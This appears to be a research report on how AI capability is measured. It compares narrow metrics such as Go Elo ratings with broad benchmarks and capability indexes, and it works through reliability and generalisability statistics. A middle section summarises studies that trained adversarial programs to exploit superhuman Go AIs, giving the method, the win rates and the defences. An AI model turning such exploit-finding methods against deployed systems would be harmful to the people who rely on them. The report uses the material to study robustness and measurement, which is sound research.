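# Narrow and Broad Measures of AI Capability: Reliability, Generalisability and the Choice of Metrics for Risk Assessment

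## The argument and the terms it uses

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how they are likely to behave in use. Most of the results are numbers, and some describe a much wider range of activities than others. A program that plays the board game Go has a rating, which is calculated from its wins and losses and predicts how often it will beat a given opponent. The rating is a narrow metric because it measures performance in one well-defined activity. A capability index, such as the one the research institute Epoch AI publishes, combines a model's results on many tests into a single figure. It is a broad metric because people use it to represent ability across many activities.

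Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a new model is dangerous enough to need extra precautions. The Go rating is exact, but superhuman skill at Go has no obvious bearing on whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The index sounds more relevant, but it is much less clear what a five-point gain means. Which of the two would the regulator learn more from?

In a single footnote to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) prefers narrow metrics because they are more trustworthy within their domain, but concedes that they reveal little about anything outside it. Vaintrob, a researcher at the organisation Forethought who posts as Lizka, published the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 February 2026.

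Decisions about AI models depend on benchmark results. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that companies now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and blog posts, where they highlight results on benchmarks they choose themselves. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measurement to Meaning* that such a classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks do not capture the risk.

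### Benchmarks and two kinds of breadth

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The practice is older than modern AI. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), from 1962 buyers of computers could consult reports on how different machines handled a few standard jobs. In the 1980s researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which consisted of a public set of training data, a group of competitors, and a referee who scored their entries. The tasks were tightly scoped, so people drew only narrow conclusions from a good score, such as that a system could recognise speech.

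Later benchmarks had names or descriptions that implied a broader scope. One of the creators of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, later described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, has "General Language Understanding" in its full title. Raji and colleagues object that the makers assembled these collections from what was easily available, without a theory of vision or of language. They argue that researchers then treated progress on the benchmarks as progress towards a general ability.

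A metric can be broad in the tasks it contains or in the claim people base on it, and it is often broad in only one of these respects. A Go rating is narrow in both, unless someone treats it as a measure of strategic thinking. A capability index is broad in both. ImageNet contains one sort of task, but people base a broad claim on it. A school exam in ten subjects contains many tasks, but the claim is modest if a teacher uses the exam only to predict marks in next year's exam in the same subjects.

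Salaudeen and colleagues show how the same score can support one claim better than another. If a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to conclude that it will also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, since the techniques overlap. Concluding from the same score that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires a much larger inference, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, about which Olympiad problems provide little evidence. They advise keeping the score and narrowing the claim. Vaintrob's preference makes most sense as a preference for metrics that are narrow in both coverage and claim, since a narrow test with a broad name has neither wide coverage nor a modest claim.

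### Reliability, construct validity and generalisability

In psychometrics (the science of psychological testing), reliability is how little a score changes when things that should not matter change, such as the sample of questions or the particular run. It is separate from how often the model succeeds, so a model that fails every question on every run has a perfectly reliable score of zero. The word also has another use in AI evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers to "AI agent reliability", which is a property of the system being tested rather than of the test.

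Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It depends on who takes the test as well as on what is in it. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, but this does not show that dogs have no intelligence. Tests that psychologists and teachers developed for humans may be similarly misleading when given to a language model.

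Generalisability is how far a score supports conclusions about tasks that were not in the test. It depends on how similar those tasks are to the tested ones. A 2026 report on statistical models for benchmark results from NIST, the US standards institute, separates two quantities. As ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy therefore involves inferring from some algebra problems to other algebra problems. Inferring from Go to cyberattacks is a different sort of inference, and a test can support the first sort without supporting the second at all.

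Each of these properties can occur largely without the others. Suppose the right answer on a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension is nearly always the longest option. A model that has learned to choose the longest option will score about the same on any sample of the questions, so the test is reliable, but it does not measure comprehension and is useless for predicting performance on reading tasks where this trick fails. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features also predict the answers to real language-model benchmarks.

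A single game of Go against one opponent has construct validity as a test of Go, because the test consists of playing Go. It is not reliable, because a rematch might have a different winner, and it provides almost no evidence of ability in other activities.

A test can be generalisable without being valid or reliable. An example would be a ten-question general-knowledge quiz that a firm sells to employers as a test of creativity. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that people's results on very different mental tests correlate positively, so the quiz gives some information about how a person would do on many tasks it does not contain. But it doesn't measure creativity, and ten other questions might have produced quite a different score.

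Poor reliability limits both construct validity and generalisability, because a score that is mostly noise cannot track anything closely. However, a perfectly stable score may still measure the wrong thing.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Vaintrob mainly discusses the vertical axis of charts that plot benchmark scores over time. People use these charts to judge whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but this works only if equal distances on the axis represent equal amounts of progress, and she argues that for most benchmarks they don't.

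The theory of measurement has names for the possibilities. Let θ be the ability that matters and s the score.

- On an ordinal scale, s rises whenever θ rises, and nothing more is known. A person who sorts days into cold, mild and hot has an ordinal scale of temperature.
- On an interval scale, s = aθ + b with a greater than zero, so equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing itself. Degrees Celsius work like this: going from 1° to 2° is the same increase as going from 2° to 3°. But 2° is not twice as hot as 1°, because the zero is a convention.
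- On a ratio scale, s = aθ. The zero is a real zero, as on the Kelvin scale, and "twice as much" makes sense.

Exam marks are confusing because they are a ratio scale of one thing and, at best, an ordinal scale of another. Six right answers are half as many again as four. Lewis points out how absurd it would be to infer that the pupil with six out of ten is 50% better at mathematics than the pupil with four, or that the gap between them is twice the gap between the pupil with four and one with three. The marks count answers perfectly well. What they do not have is a known, straight-line relation to mathematical ability. (Lewis's essay is a longer treatment of Vaintrob's theme, and he thanks her for comments on drafts, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

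Vaintrob uses the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Her figures cover its first three tiers, which hold 300 problems; by the time she wrote, the benchmark also had an extra-difficult fourth tier and a set of open problems. If a model's score on the 300 rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. A new training method may have made the model better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may all need one skill that the model has acquired. The score is the same in both cases, so the only way to find out is to look at which problems the model solved. The ranking of models can also depend on the tier. She describes a pair of models of which one does better on the ordinary tiers and the other on the hardest tier, and it is hard to say which is better at mathematics.

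How much this matters depends on the decision. An assessor checking whether a new model is more capable than one already on the market needs only a ranking. An assessor extending a trend line to predict when models will reach a dangerous level needs at least an interval scale, or a tested relation between the score and the danger.

### Three kinds of metric, and the footnote

Vaintrob sorts metrics by where their units come from. Her "natural" metrics directly estimate a real-world quantity, such as the profits an AI agent makes, how much faster people work with AI help than without it (measured in experiments called uplift studies), or the length of task a model can usually complete (the "time horizon" published by the evaluation organisation METR). These metrics are harder to obtain, but their units already have a meaning.

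"Toy" metrics have units built into the activity. One example is the Elo rating, which measures players' strength so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result when those players meet. Another is the Brier score, which grades probability forecasts by how far they fall from what happened. She writes that such metrics are crisp but reflect the quantities people care about less directly.

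Everything else is a collection of tasks with a rule for adding up the results. The typical collection is a "grab-bag", scored by the fraction of tasks completed, and she counts several of the best-known AI benchmarks as grab-bags. She makes an exception for unusually thoughtful collections, whose makers commit to measuring a specific phenomenon, choose tasks on a principle and check the scores against real outcomes. Her example is GDPval, which tries to draw a representative sample of knowledge work and has judges compare AI and human output without knowing which is which. Even there, she is cautious about treating the score as a measurement.

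The footnote on narrow metrics hangs from the "toy" class, so an Elo rating is the kind of thing she has in mind. Laid out as premises, it runs:

1. Within their domain, narrow metrics are more reliable than broad metrics are within theirs.
2. Narrow metrics are harder to generalise from. (What, she asks, does "superhuman at Go" mean for AI risk levels?)
3. People are bad at making "natural" metrics of general ability.
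4. Therefore she would "rather have weaker generalizability I can trust".

In a note at the top of the post, she warns that she has not vetted it carefully and has "no real background in benchmarking or statistics". The footnote gives no data and is best read as a conjecture, though one clear enough to check.

In a post about units, "reliable" probably means something like "trustworthy", which covers a stable score, a score that measures the right thing, and a scale with meaningful intervals. A metric might do well on one of these and badly on another, and a small domain doesn't guarantee any of them. Burden asks what one should say of the chess computer Deep Blue if it could defeat the world champion and then lose to an amateur. Even within chess, games vary enormously, and a rating from one group of opponents may not hold against another.

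Burden also gives a reason to expect breadth to make matters worse. Suppose tasks vary along several dimensions and a tester wants to try every combination of ten values on each. Two dimensions need 100 tests and six need a million. No broad test comes near that coverage, so its makers must choose which combinations to include, and their choice affects the score.

Vaintrob doubts that the distortions cancel out across many benchmarks, because the same habits and incentives shape many of them at once. Twenty benchmarks showing one trend might be equivalent to about three independent observations. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) goes further, arguing that narrow benchmarks cannot characterise broader capabilities even in aggregate.

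Her readers were less pessimistic. One pointed to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) as an attempt at a general measure that predicts better than ordinary exams do. Another, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, defended plain percentage scores on the grounds that society uses such marks to sort people into jobs and is more productive as a result. This is a fair point about people, whose exam results are linked to how well they do at work, but evaluators have to establish that link afresh for AI systems.

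The step to the conclusion is the weakest part of the footnote. The first premise is about trusting a metric within its domain, such as using a Go rating to judge skill at Go. The conclusion is about trusting what the metric implies outside that domain, and even an accurate rating can be a poor basis for inferences about AI risk. The conclusion follows only if the limited inferences a narrow metric supports are also shown to be sound and to concern something the risk assessor needs to know. Vaintrob herself is somewhat more optimistic about a third option, tracking patterns across sets of narrow benchmarks, which would keep the separate scores and still cover more than one activity.

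The next section starts with game ratings, the most favourable case for the premise that narrow metrics deserve more trust in their own domain. The sections on reliability and on training for the test cover harder cases for that premise, examining whether breadth really makes a score less stable and what happens to a score once developers try to raise it. The section on generalisability examines how little a result on one task shows about others. The sections on capability indexes and on metrics in real-world units consider whether good general measures are as hard to make as Vaintrob supposes. The report then assesses her conclusion, first for narrow tests of dangerous capabilities, which are much more closely tied to harm than Go ratings are, and then for the choice of metrics in an actual risk decision.

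## Game ratings as narrow metrics

In two-player games such as chess and Go, the rules stay the same from one test to the next, and nobody has to judge the quality of the result because it is clear who won. Testers can also run as many new games as they can pay for, even between two programs that have already played a thousand. By contrast, a mathematics benchmark might have only 300 problems, and its scores become suspect once those problems have leaked into a model's training data.

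Lewis describes a further advantage of games, which is that being good at a game is almost the same thing as being likely to win it. A chess player who beats everyone is good at chess, whatever mixture of calculation, judgement and memorised openings produces the wins. So construct validity, which is hard to establish for most benchmarks, takes almost no effort to establish for games.

### How a rating works

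The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, turns results into numbers. If player A's rating is d points above player B's, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.50 each. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With K at 20, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat. If the lead is correct, these gains and losses cancel out over many games.

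The formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player a strength π and sets A's chance of beating B at π_A / (π_A + π_B). Writing π as 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, turns one formula into the other. The two scales contain the same information, but Bradley–Terry strength is a ratio scale of winning odds. A strength of zero means losing to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, which adds about 120 points on the Elo scale. Elo ratings are only an interval scale, because adding 500 to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Lewis remarks that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has about double Lewis's rating, but this doesn't mean that Lewis is half as good at chess.

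More games make a rating more precise, at a known rate. If two equal players never draw, 100 games will, 19 times out of 20, measure the gap between them to within about 70 points. The margin falls to about 22 points with 1,000 games and about 7 with 10,000.

The model also has the advantage of being testable. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at three to one, the model predicts that A will beat C at nine to one, which anyone can check by arranging the games. A percentage score on a benchmark gives no comparable prediction.

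However, a rating point has meaning only within one game. Lewis points out that the stronger tennis player wins more dependably than the stronger football team, and that luck matters more in poker and backgammon than in chess. A 100-point lead at poker may therefore reflect a much larger difference in skill than a 100-point lead at chess.

### The forecast of computer chess

A stable scale makes it possible to extend a trend. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). They extended the line, and it reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him.

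This would have been hard with a percentage score, which has to flatten out as it approaches 100. Elo ratings have no such ceiling short of perfect play, and a 100-point gain meant the same change in winning odds in 1965 as in 1995. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard the forecast as an exception in a field where most predictions have done badly. They suggest that other forecasters failed because their targets, such as "machine intelligence", were much vaguer than a chess rating.

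One successful forecast is weak evidence, especially because people remember the forecasts that came true. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch by only 3½ to 2½, so the exact year of its victory was partly luck. The forecast also used chess ratings to predict a chess rating, and it gave no date for anything else a computer might learn to do.

### Ratings depend on the opponents

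The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the level of the scale depends on who is in the pool of players. Two chess clubs that never play each other could each start their members at 1500 and have a best player who reaches 1900. If one club consists of children who learned the rules last month, its best player would lose to most of the other club's 1400-rated players, but no number of games within the clubs would reveal this. *LLM Chess*, a project that rates language models at chess, therefore warns against comparing ratings from the website Chess.com with those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

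Games between the two pools would connect the scales, but they help little if one side always wins, which is roughly what happens when people play the best Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used a chain of comparisons to place KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, on the rating scale of human professionals.

The chain starts with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the world's top player, then rated 3845, at least 90% of the time, which puts its rating at 4245 or higher. They admit that the 20 wins do not fully justify this assumption, since a true win rate of about 83% could also produce such a run. They then used results between programs to estimate a rating of about 4500 for KataGo with 512 steps of look-ahead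 search per move, more than 600 points above any human. But they note that their method "critically assumes the transitivity of Elo", which means that the odds have to multiply along the chain as the Elo formula requires.

Near-perfect play causes another problem for ratings. Lewis observes that losing a high-level chess game takes a clear mistake. The best engines no longer make any, so they nearly always draw from the normal starting position. Suppose engine A wins 2 games out of 100 against engine B and draws the other 98. Its score is 0.51, which corresponds to a rating lead of 7 points. To separate such engines, testers start the games from positions that already favour one side. If A now wins 30 games, draws 60 and loses 10, its score is 0.60 and its lead is 70 points. The lead has grown tenfold because the testers chose different openings, although the engines are the same. Lewis wonders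 whether these tournaments measure another part of chess skill or whether the engines are no longer really playing chess. Burden's complaint about broad tests, that the makers' choice of tasks affects the score, also applies here within a single game.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues showed how badly multiplying odds can fail. They trained a program, called an adversary, to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but it could not see the network's internal numbers. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

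Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so its training rewarded any moves that beat KataGo, whether or not they were good Go. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, before giving KataGo increasing amounts of search. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

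The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any person. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet a novice among the researchers beat the adversary. The researchers also let the public play against it on a Go server for a month, and it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games.

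No single rating fits these results. A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Adding this to KataGo's estimated rating puts the adversary above 5100, well over a thousand points ahead of the best human. On the same scale, a weak professional is rated about 2700, and a 17-kyu player would be far lower.

The same contradiction appears with programs the adversary had never trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a weak amateur, had beaten the adversary. In a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the same researcher calculates that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would have a rating of about 3245 and rank among the best 250 in the world.

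Researchers had long known that results can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. But Czarnecki and colleagues argued in a 2020 paper, which Wang and colleagues cite, that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so cycles should be rare among strong players. KataGo was a strong player, yet it was part of such a cycle.

People could also learn the adversary's approach. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. This comes close to Burden's imagined case of Deep Blue losing to an amateur.

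KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those the adversary had produced. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training it won again, but less often. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against each of three defences: the developers' continued retraining, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new Go program with a different type of neural network.

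| Version of the Go program | Search steps per move | Games the adversary won | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, retrained, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
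| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New network type | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows differ in the amount of search and in how long the adversary trained, so they do not form a trend. The defences did help. The adversary that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps, although another adversary still won 42% at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources, but they could not produce a program that held up against an opponent that could keep looking for new weaknesses.

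### Was KataGo superhuman?

In asking about "superhuman at Go", Vaintrob assumes that the phrase has a clear meaning within Go. The KataGo results make even this less certain.

If a Go rating is reliable, it should not matter who the opponent is once the opponent's own rating is known. This held well enough for KataGo among ordinary opponents. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Those games made the rating more precise but did not reveal the weakness, because none of the opponents played like the adversary. More trials reduce the noise in a sample, but they do not measure performance against types of opponent that the sample leaves out.

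Some readers of the LessWrong post thought its title was unfair. One argued that the researchers had studied KataGo with an enormous number of queries, and that if someone did the same to a simulated Magnus Carlsen, it would be doubtful that they had really beaten him. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that the match score does not reflect where a player's knowledge comes from.

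The reply is right about the score, but the objection reflects a real difference between people and programs. A human champion who lost twice to the same strange plan would look for an answer, whereas Wang and colleagues note that a bot stays the same while its opponents adjust to it. Anyone who relies on a fixed AI system that strangers can probe for as long as they like has to worry about the kind of attack the LessWrong commenter wanted to discount.

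The researchers and KataGo's developer now use more careful wording. In *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (Scientific American, July 2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, says his team now uses "typically superhuman". David Wu, who first developed KataGo, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. The word "superhuman" on its own covers both average and worst-case performance, but an Elo rating is evidence only about the average.

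Even the average advantage is hard to measure, as a match in July 2026 showed. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game and won the next two.

According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought that a single win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. Estimates could differ this widely because people and top programs so rarely play games that either side might win. Shin himself said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. His caution is reasonable, because a player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least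 two out of three about 22% of the time. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* also mentions a 20-second limit for KataGo, which might have played better with more time.

### Rating language models on games

General-purpose language models now have game ratings too. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, opened Game Arena, where models play against each other in public. OpenAI's o3 won the first event, a knockout chess tournament between eight models. The standard of play was low. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, an article on Chess.com, quotes a launch announcement which said that models did "not very well" at games.

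A knockout tournament measures playing strength poorly because one bad match eliminates a model. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* therefore promised a separate ranking in which every pair of models would meet more than a hundred times. The organisers' later statement, quoted by Chessdom, puts the number at 40 or more. If each meeting was one game, 40 meetings per pair gave each of the eight models 280 games and a margin of error of about ±40 rating points. A hundred meetings per pair would have reduced the margin to about ±26. Models close together in the ranking could easily be in the wrong order.

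By February 2026, two of Google's own models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, had the highest chess ratings. Kelly (2026) adds in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that they also led at Werewolf, a game in which players talk to work out who among them is secretly on the other side. Game Arena added poker at the same time.

Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, presents chess as a test of strategic reasoning and Werewolf as a test of the "soft skills" that AI assistants need in business. These are broad claims based on narrow metrics. A Werewolf rating is evidence of how well a model plays Werewolf, and whether it also predicts how well the model would negotiate a contract is a question of generalisability.

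Ranking first among language models is also weak evidence of how well a model would play against people. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games and found that none could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays at the level of a human amateur. Some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. Such papers usually appear months after the experiments, so the result may not hold for the newest models, but it shows that the best model in a pool can still be weak by human standards.

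*LLM Chess* tries to connect its ratings to a wider scale. It first measures a random player against Dragon, a conventional chess engine whose difficulty settings correspond to known ratings. Many of the language models then play the random player, and others play Dragon directly. Like the estimate for KataGo, the resulting ratings rely on a chain of comparisons and so depend on transitivity.

The harness, the software around the model during a test, also affects the ratings. GameTheAI, a small project that rates models across five games including tic-tac-toe, enters the same model once with text input and once with images of the board. In its *February 2026 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 has 1143 points with text and 1074 with images. This 69-point gap is large in a table where 166 points separate first place from last. But each entry had played about 270 games on average, so chance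 could account for much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

Illegal moves can have a greater effect. A conventional engine's code generates only legal moves, but a language model writes its move as text and may write an illegal one. *LLM Chess* records how far games get before the model's errors end them. A score of 50% means that the model's games end after an average of 100 of the 200 moves allowed.

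Suppose a model makes an illegal move once in a hundred attempts, and would score 0.75 against some opponent if all its moves were legal, which is a lead of 190 rating points. It has about a 67% chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one. If the harness counts an illegal move as a loss, the model's score falls to 0.50 and its lead disappears. If the harness allows one retry, and the retry is no more likely to be illegal than the first attempt, the model completes more than 99% of its games and keeps nearly all of its lead.

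Which of these ratings to use depends on the claim it has to support. Keeping to the rules is part of playing chess, so forfeits belong in a measure of how well the model plays unaided. They are mostly noise in a measure of how well it plans, which would be better tested with a harness that supplies a list of legal moves.

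## Reliability: whether breadth makes a score less stable

Vaintrob's first premise is that narrow metrics are more reliable within their domain than broad metrics are within theirs. The simplest objection is that broad benchmarks usually contain more questions than narrow ones, and asking more questions makes a benchmark score more precise, just as playing more games makes a chess rating more precise. Judged by the number of questions alone, the broad score should be more stable.

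Suppose a benchmark's n questions are a random sample from a large supply of similar questions, and a model would answer a fraction p of the whole supply correctly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the model's score on the sample and p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true score is 50%, a sample of 100 questions gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, and about 95% of such samples will put the score within 10 points of the true one. With 1,000 questions the margin is about 3 points. If one model's true score is 50% and another's is 55%, testing them on separate samples of 100 questions will rank them in the wrong order more than a fifth of the time. With samples of 1,000 this happens about 1% of the time.

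The formula works badly for small tests. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 86% would also get full marks about one time in 20. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova whose title advises against using this kind of approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions.

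### Tasks are a sample too

The formula covers only luck in the choice of questions, but the makers of a broad benchmark also choose which tasks to include. Take some invented figures. A benchmark has ten tasks with 100 questions each, and the tasks are a random sample from a wider domain. The model averages about 50%, but its true success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance of its overall score, as an estimate for the whole domain, has two parts:

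- from the choice of tasks, 20²/10 = 40
- from the choice of questions, 5²/10 = 2.5

The total is 42.5 and its square root is 6.5, so the margin is about ±13 points. If the standard deviation between tasks is only 5 points, the total is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 and the margin is about ±4.4 points. Both benchmarks have 1,000 questions, and the simple formula gives ±3 points for each.

In the first case, increasing the number of questions to 10,000 per task reduces the margin only from ±13 to about ±12.4. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over 40 tasks reduces it to about ±7.

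If the makers instead put all 1,000 questions into one task, the score is within about 3 points of the model's true success rate on that task, but its margin as an estimate for the whole domain is about ±39. The premise compares each metric with its own domain, so the narrow test's ±3 should be set against the broad test's ±4.4 or ±13. On these figures Vaintrob is right, though how much this matters depends on how alike the tasks are.

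This result may not hold in two cases. A firm that will use a model for exactly the ten tasks in the benchmark doesn't need to consider other tasks, so its margin is ±3 after all. And a domain with a narrow name may still contain very different tasks. Go is an example if each type of opponent counts as a task, because KataGo beat nearly everyone but lost 97% of its games against one adversary.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, measured the effect of both kinds of sampling using the scores of 37 models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark with 16 core "scenarios" and about 65,000 questions. They wanted to know how the ranking would have changed if HELM's makers had picked other scenarios or questions, so they drew scenarios at random from the existing ones, with some counted twice and others left out, and recalculated the ranking. They repeated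 this 1,000 times, and ran the same test on questions.

The results depended heavily on the choice of scenarios and hardly at all on the choice of questions. Reliability dropped sharply when the researchers used fewer scenarios. With a tenth of the questions, the ranking of models was nearly the same, and with one four-hundredth, the models still fell into the same small groups. The researchers therefore advise anyone who needs a cheaper benchmark to cut questions and keep the scenarios.

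Perlitz and colleagues also advise against grouping datasets before averaging them: "Don't aggregate if possible, it hurts reliability". HELM groups about 40 datasets into its 16 scenarios and gives each scenario equal weight. When they counted every dataset separately, the chance that the top two models would swap places fell from 22% to 14%. This doesn't support narrow metrics, because the ungrouped score is still an average over all the datasets. It is steadier because the weight is spread over 40 units instead of 16, and the improvement is roughly what we would expect from the calculation with 40 tasks.

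### How far the tasks agree

The discussion so far has been about how close one model's score is to its true value. Psychometricians more often ask how well a test separates the people who take it. Their reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between test-takers. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is noise, to 1, when none of it is.

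Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for it in 1910. If a test has k items and the average correlation between two items is r, the reliability of the total score is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

An item can be a single question or a whole task. A correlation of 0.3 between items means that models that do well on one item have a moderate tendency to do well on another. Ten such items give a reliability of R = 3/3.7, or 0.81. If the correlation is only 0.1, the test needs about 39 items to reach the same reliability.

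This supports the premise, since items from one narrow activity usually correlate more strongly than items from many activities, which makes a narrow test more reliable than a broad one with the same number of items. But a broad test can make up for weaker correlations by using more items, and 39 is a modest number for a benchmark.

A high coefficient can also be worthless. If a test repeats one question ten times and a model always gives the same answer, r is 1 and reliability is perfect, but the test provides no more information than the single question.

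### Splitting the noise by its source

The Spearman–Brown formula accounts for one source of noise, the choice of items. AI scores also depend on the harness, the wording of the prompt and sometimes another AI model that grades the answers. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for measuring each source of noise separately. An evaluator collects scores under many combinations of conditions, estimates how much each condition contributes to the variance, and then calculates how reliable a different test design would be.

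The method requires the evaluator to decide first what counts as signal. Some variation is harmless when the aim is to rank models, because a benchmark that is equally hard for every model lowers all the scores without changing their order. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 43% of the variance in scores arose because some benchmarks were harder than others. My invented ±13 points would therefore shrink in a comparison of two models if the same tasks were hard for both. Rankings become less stable when some tasks suit one model better than another.

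Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Nine of the benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with nearly 30,000 attempts by 54 models through 13 harnesses. For a single benchmark with t tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is

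R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × harness)/h + V(rest)/(t × h)].

V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models. V(model × task) is the variance from certain tasks suiting certain models, and V(model × harness) is the same for harnesses. If tasks were the only source of noise, the reliability formula would reduce to the Spearman–Brown formula. As t grows, the terms divided by t shrink towards zero, but the harness term doesn't change. If V(model) and V(model × harness) both equal 1 and there are two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks there are.

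The real benchmarks behaved this way. Unlimited extra tasks would have added at most 0.10 to the reliability of any model ranking. Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, had a reliability of 0.148 and could only have reached 0.153. CORE-Bench Hard separated the models best, with just 45 tasks.

Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. On the same tests, the reliability of a narrower claim, the ranking of fixed pairs of model and harness, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. An assessor can therefore rely on these benchmarks far more to rank finished products than to rank the models inside them. The actual scores were substantially less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark, which matters to anyone who applies a fixed threshold.

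The study also tested breadth directly by ranking models across diverse agent tasks. The ranking's projected reliability was about 0.44 when all tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number came from nine. The Spearman–Brown formula would raise 0.44 to 0.88 for nine benchmarks. The projected 0.75 is lower because some of the noise, including noise from harnesses, does not shrink when the total number of tasks stays fixed. Breadth also saved money. Running the full set cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for about $8,100.

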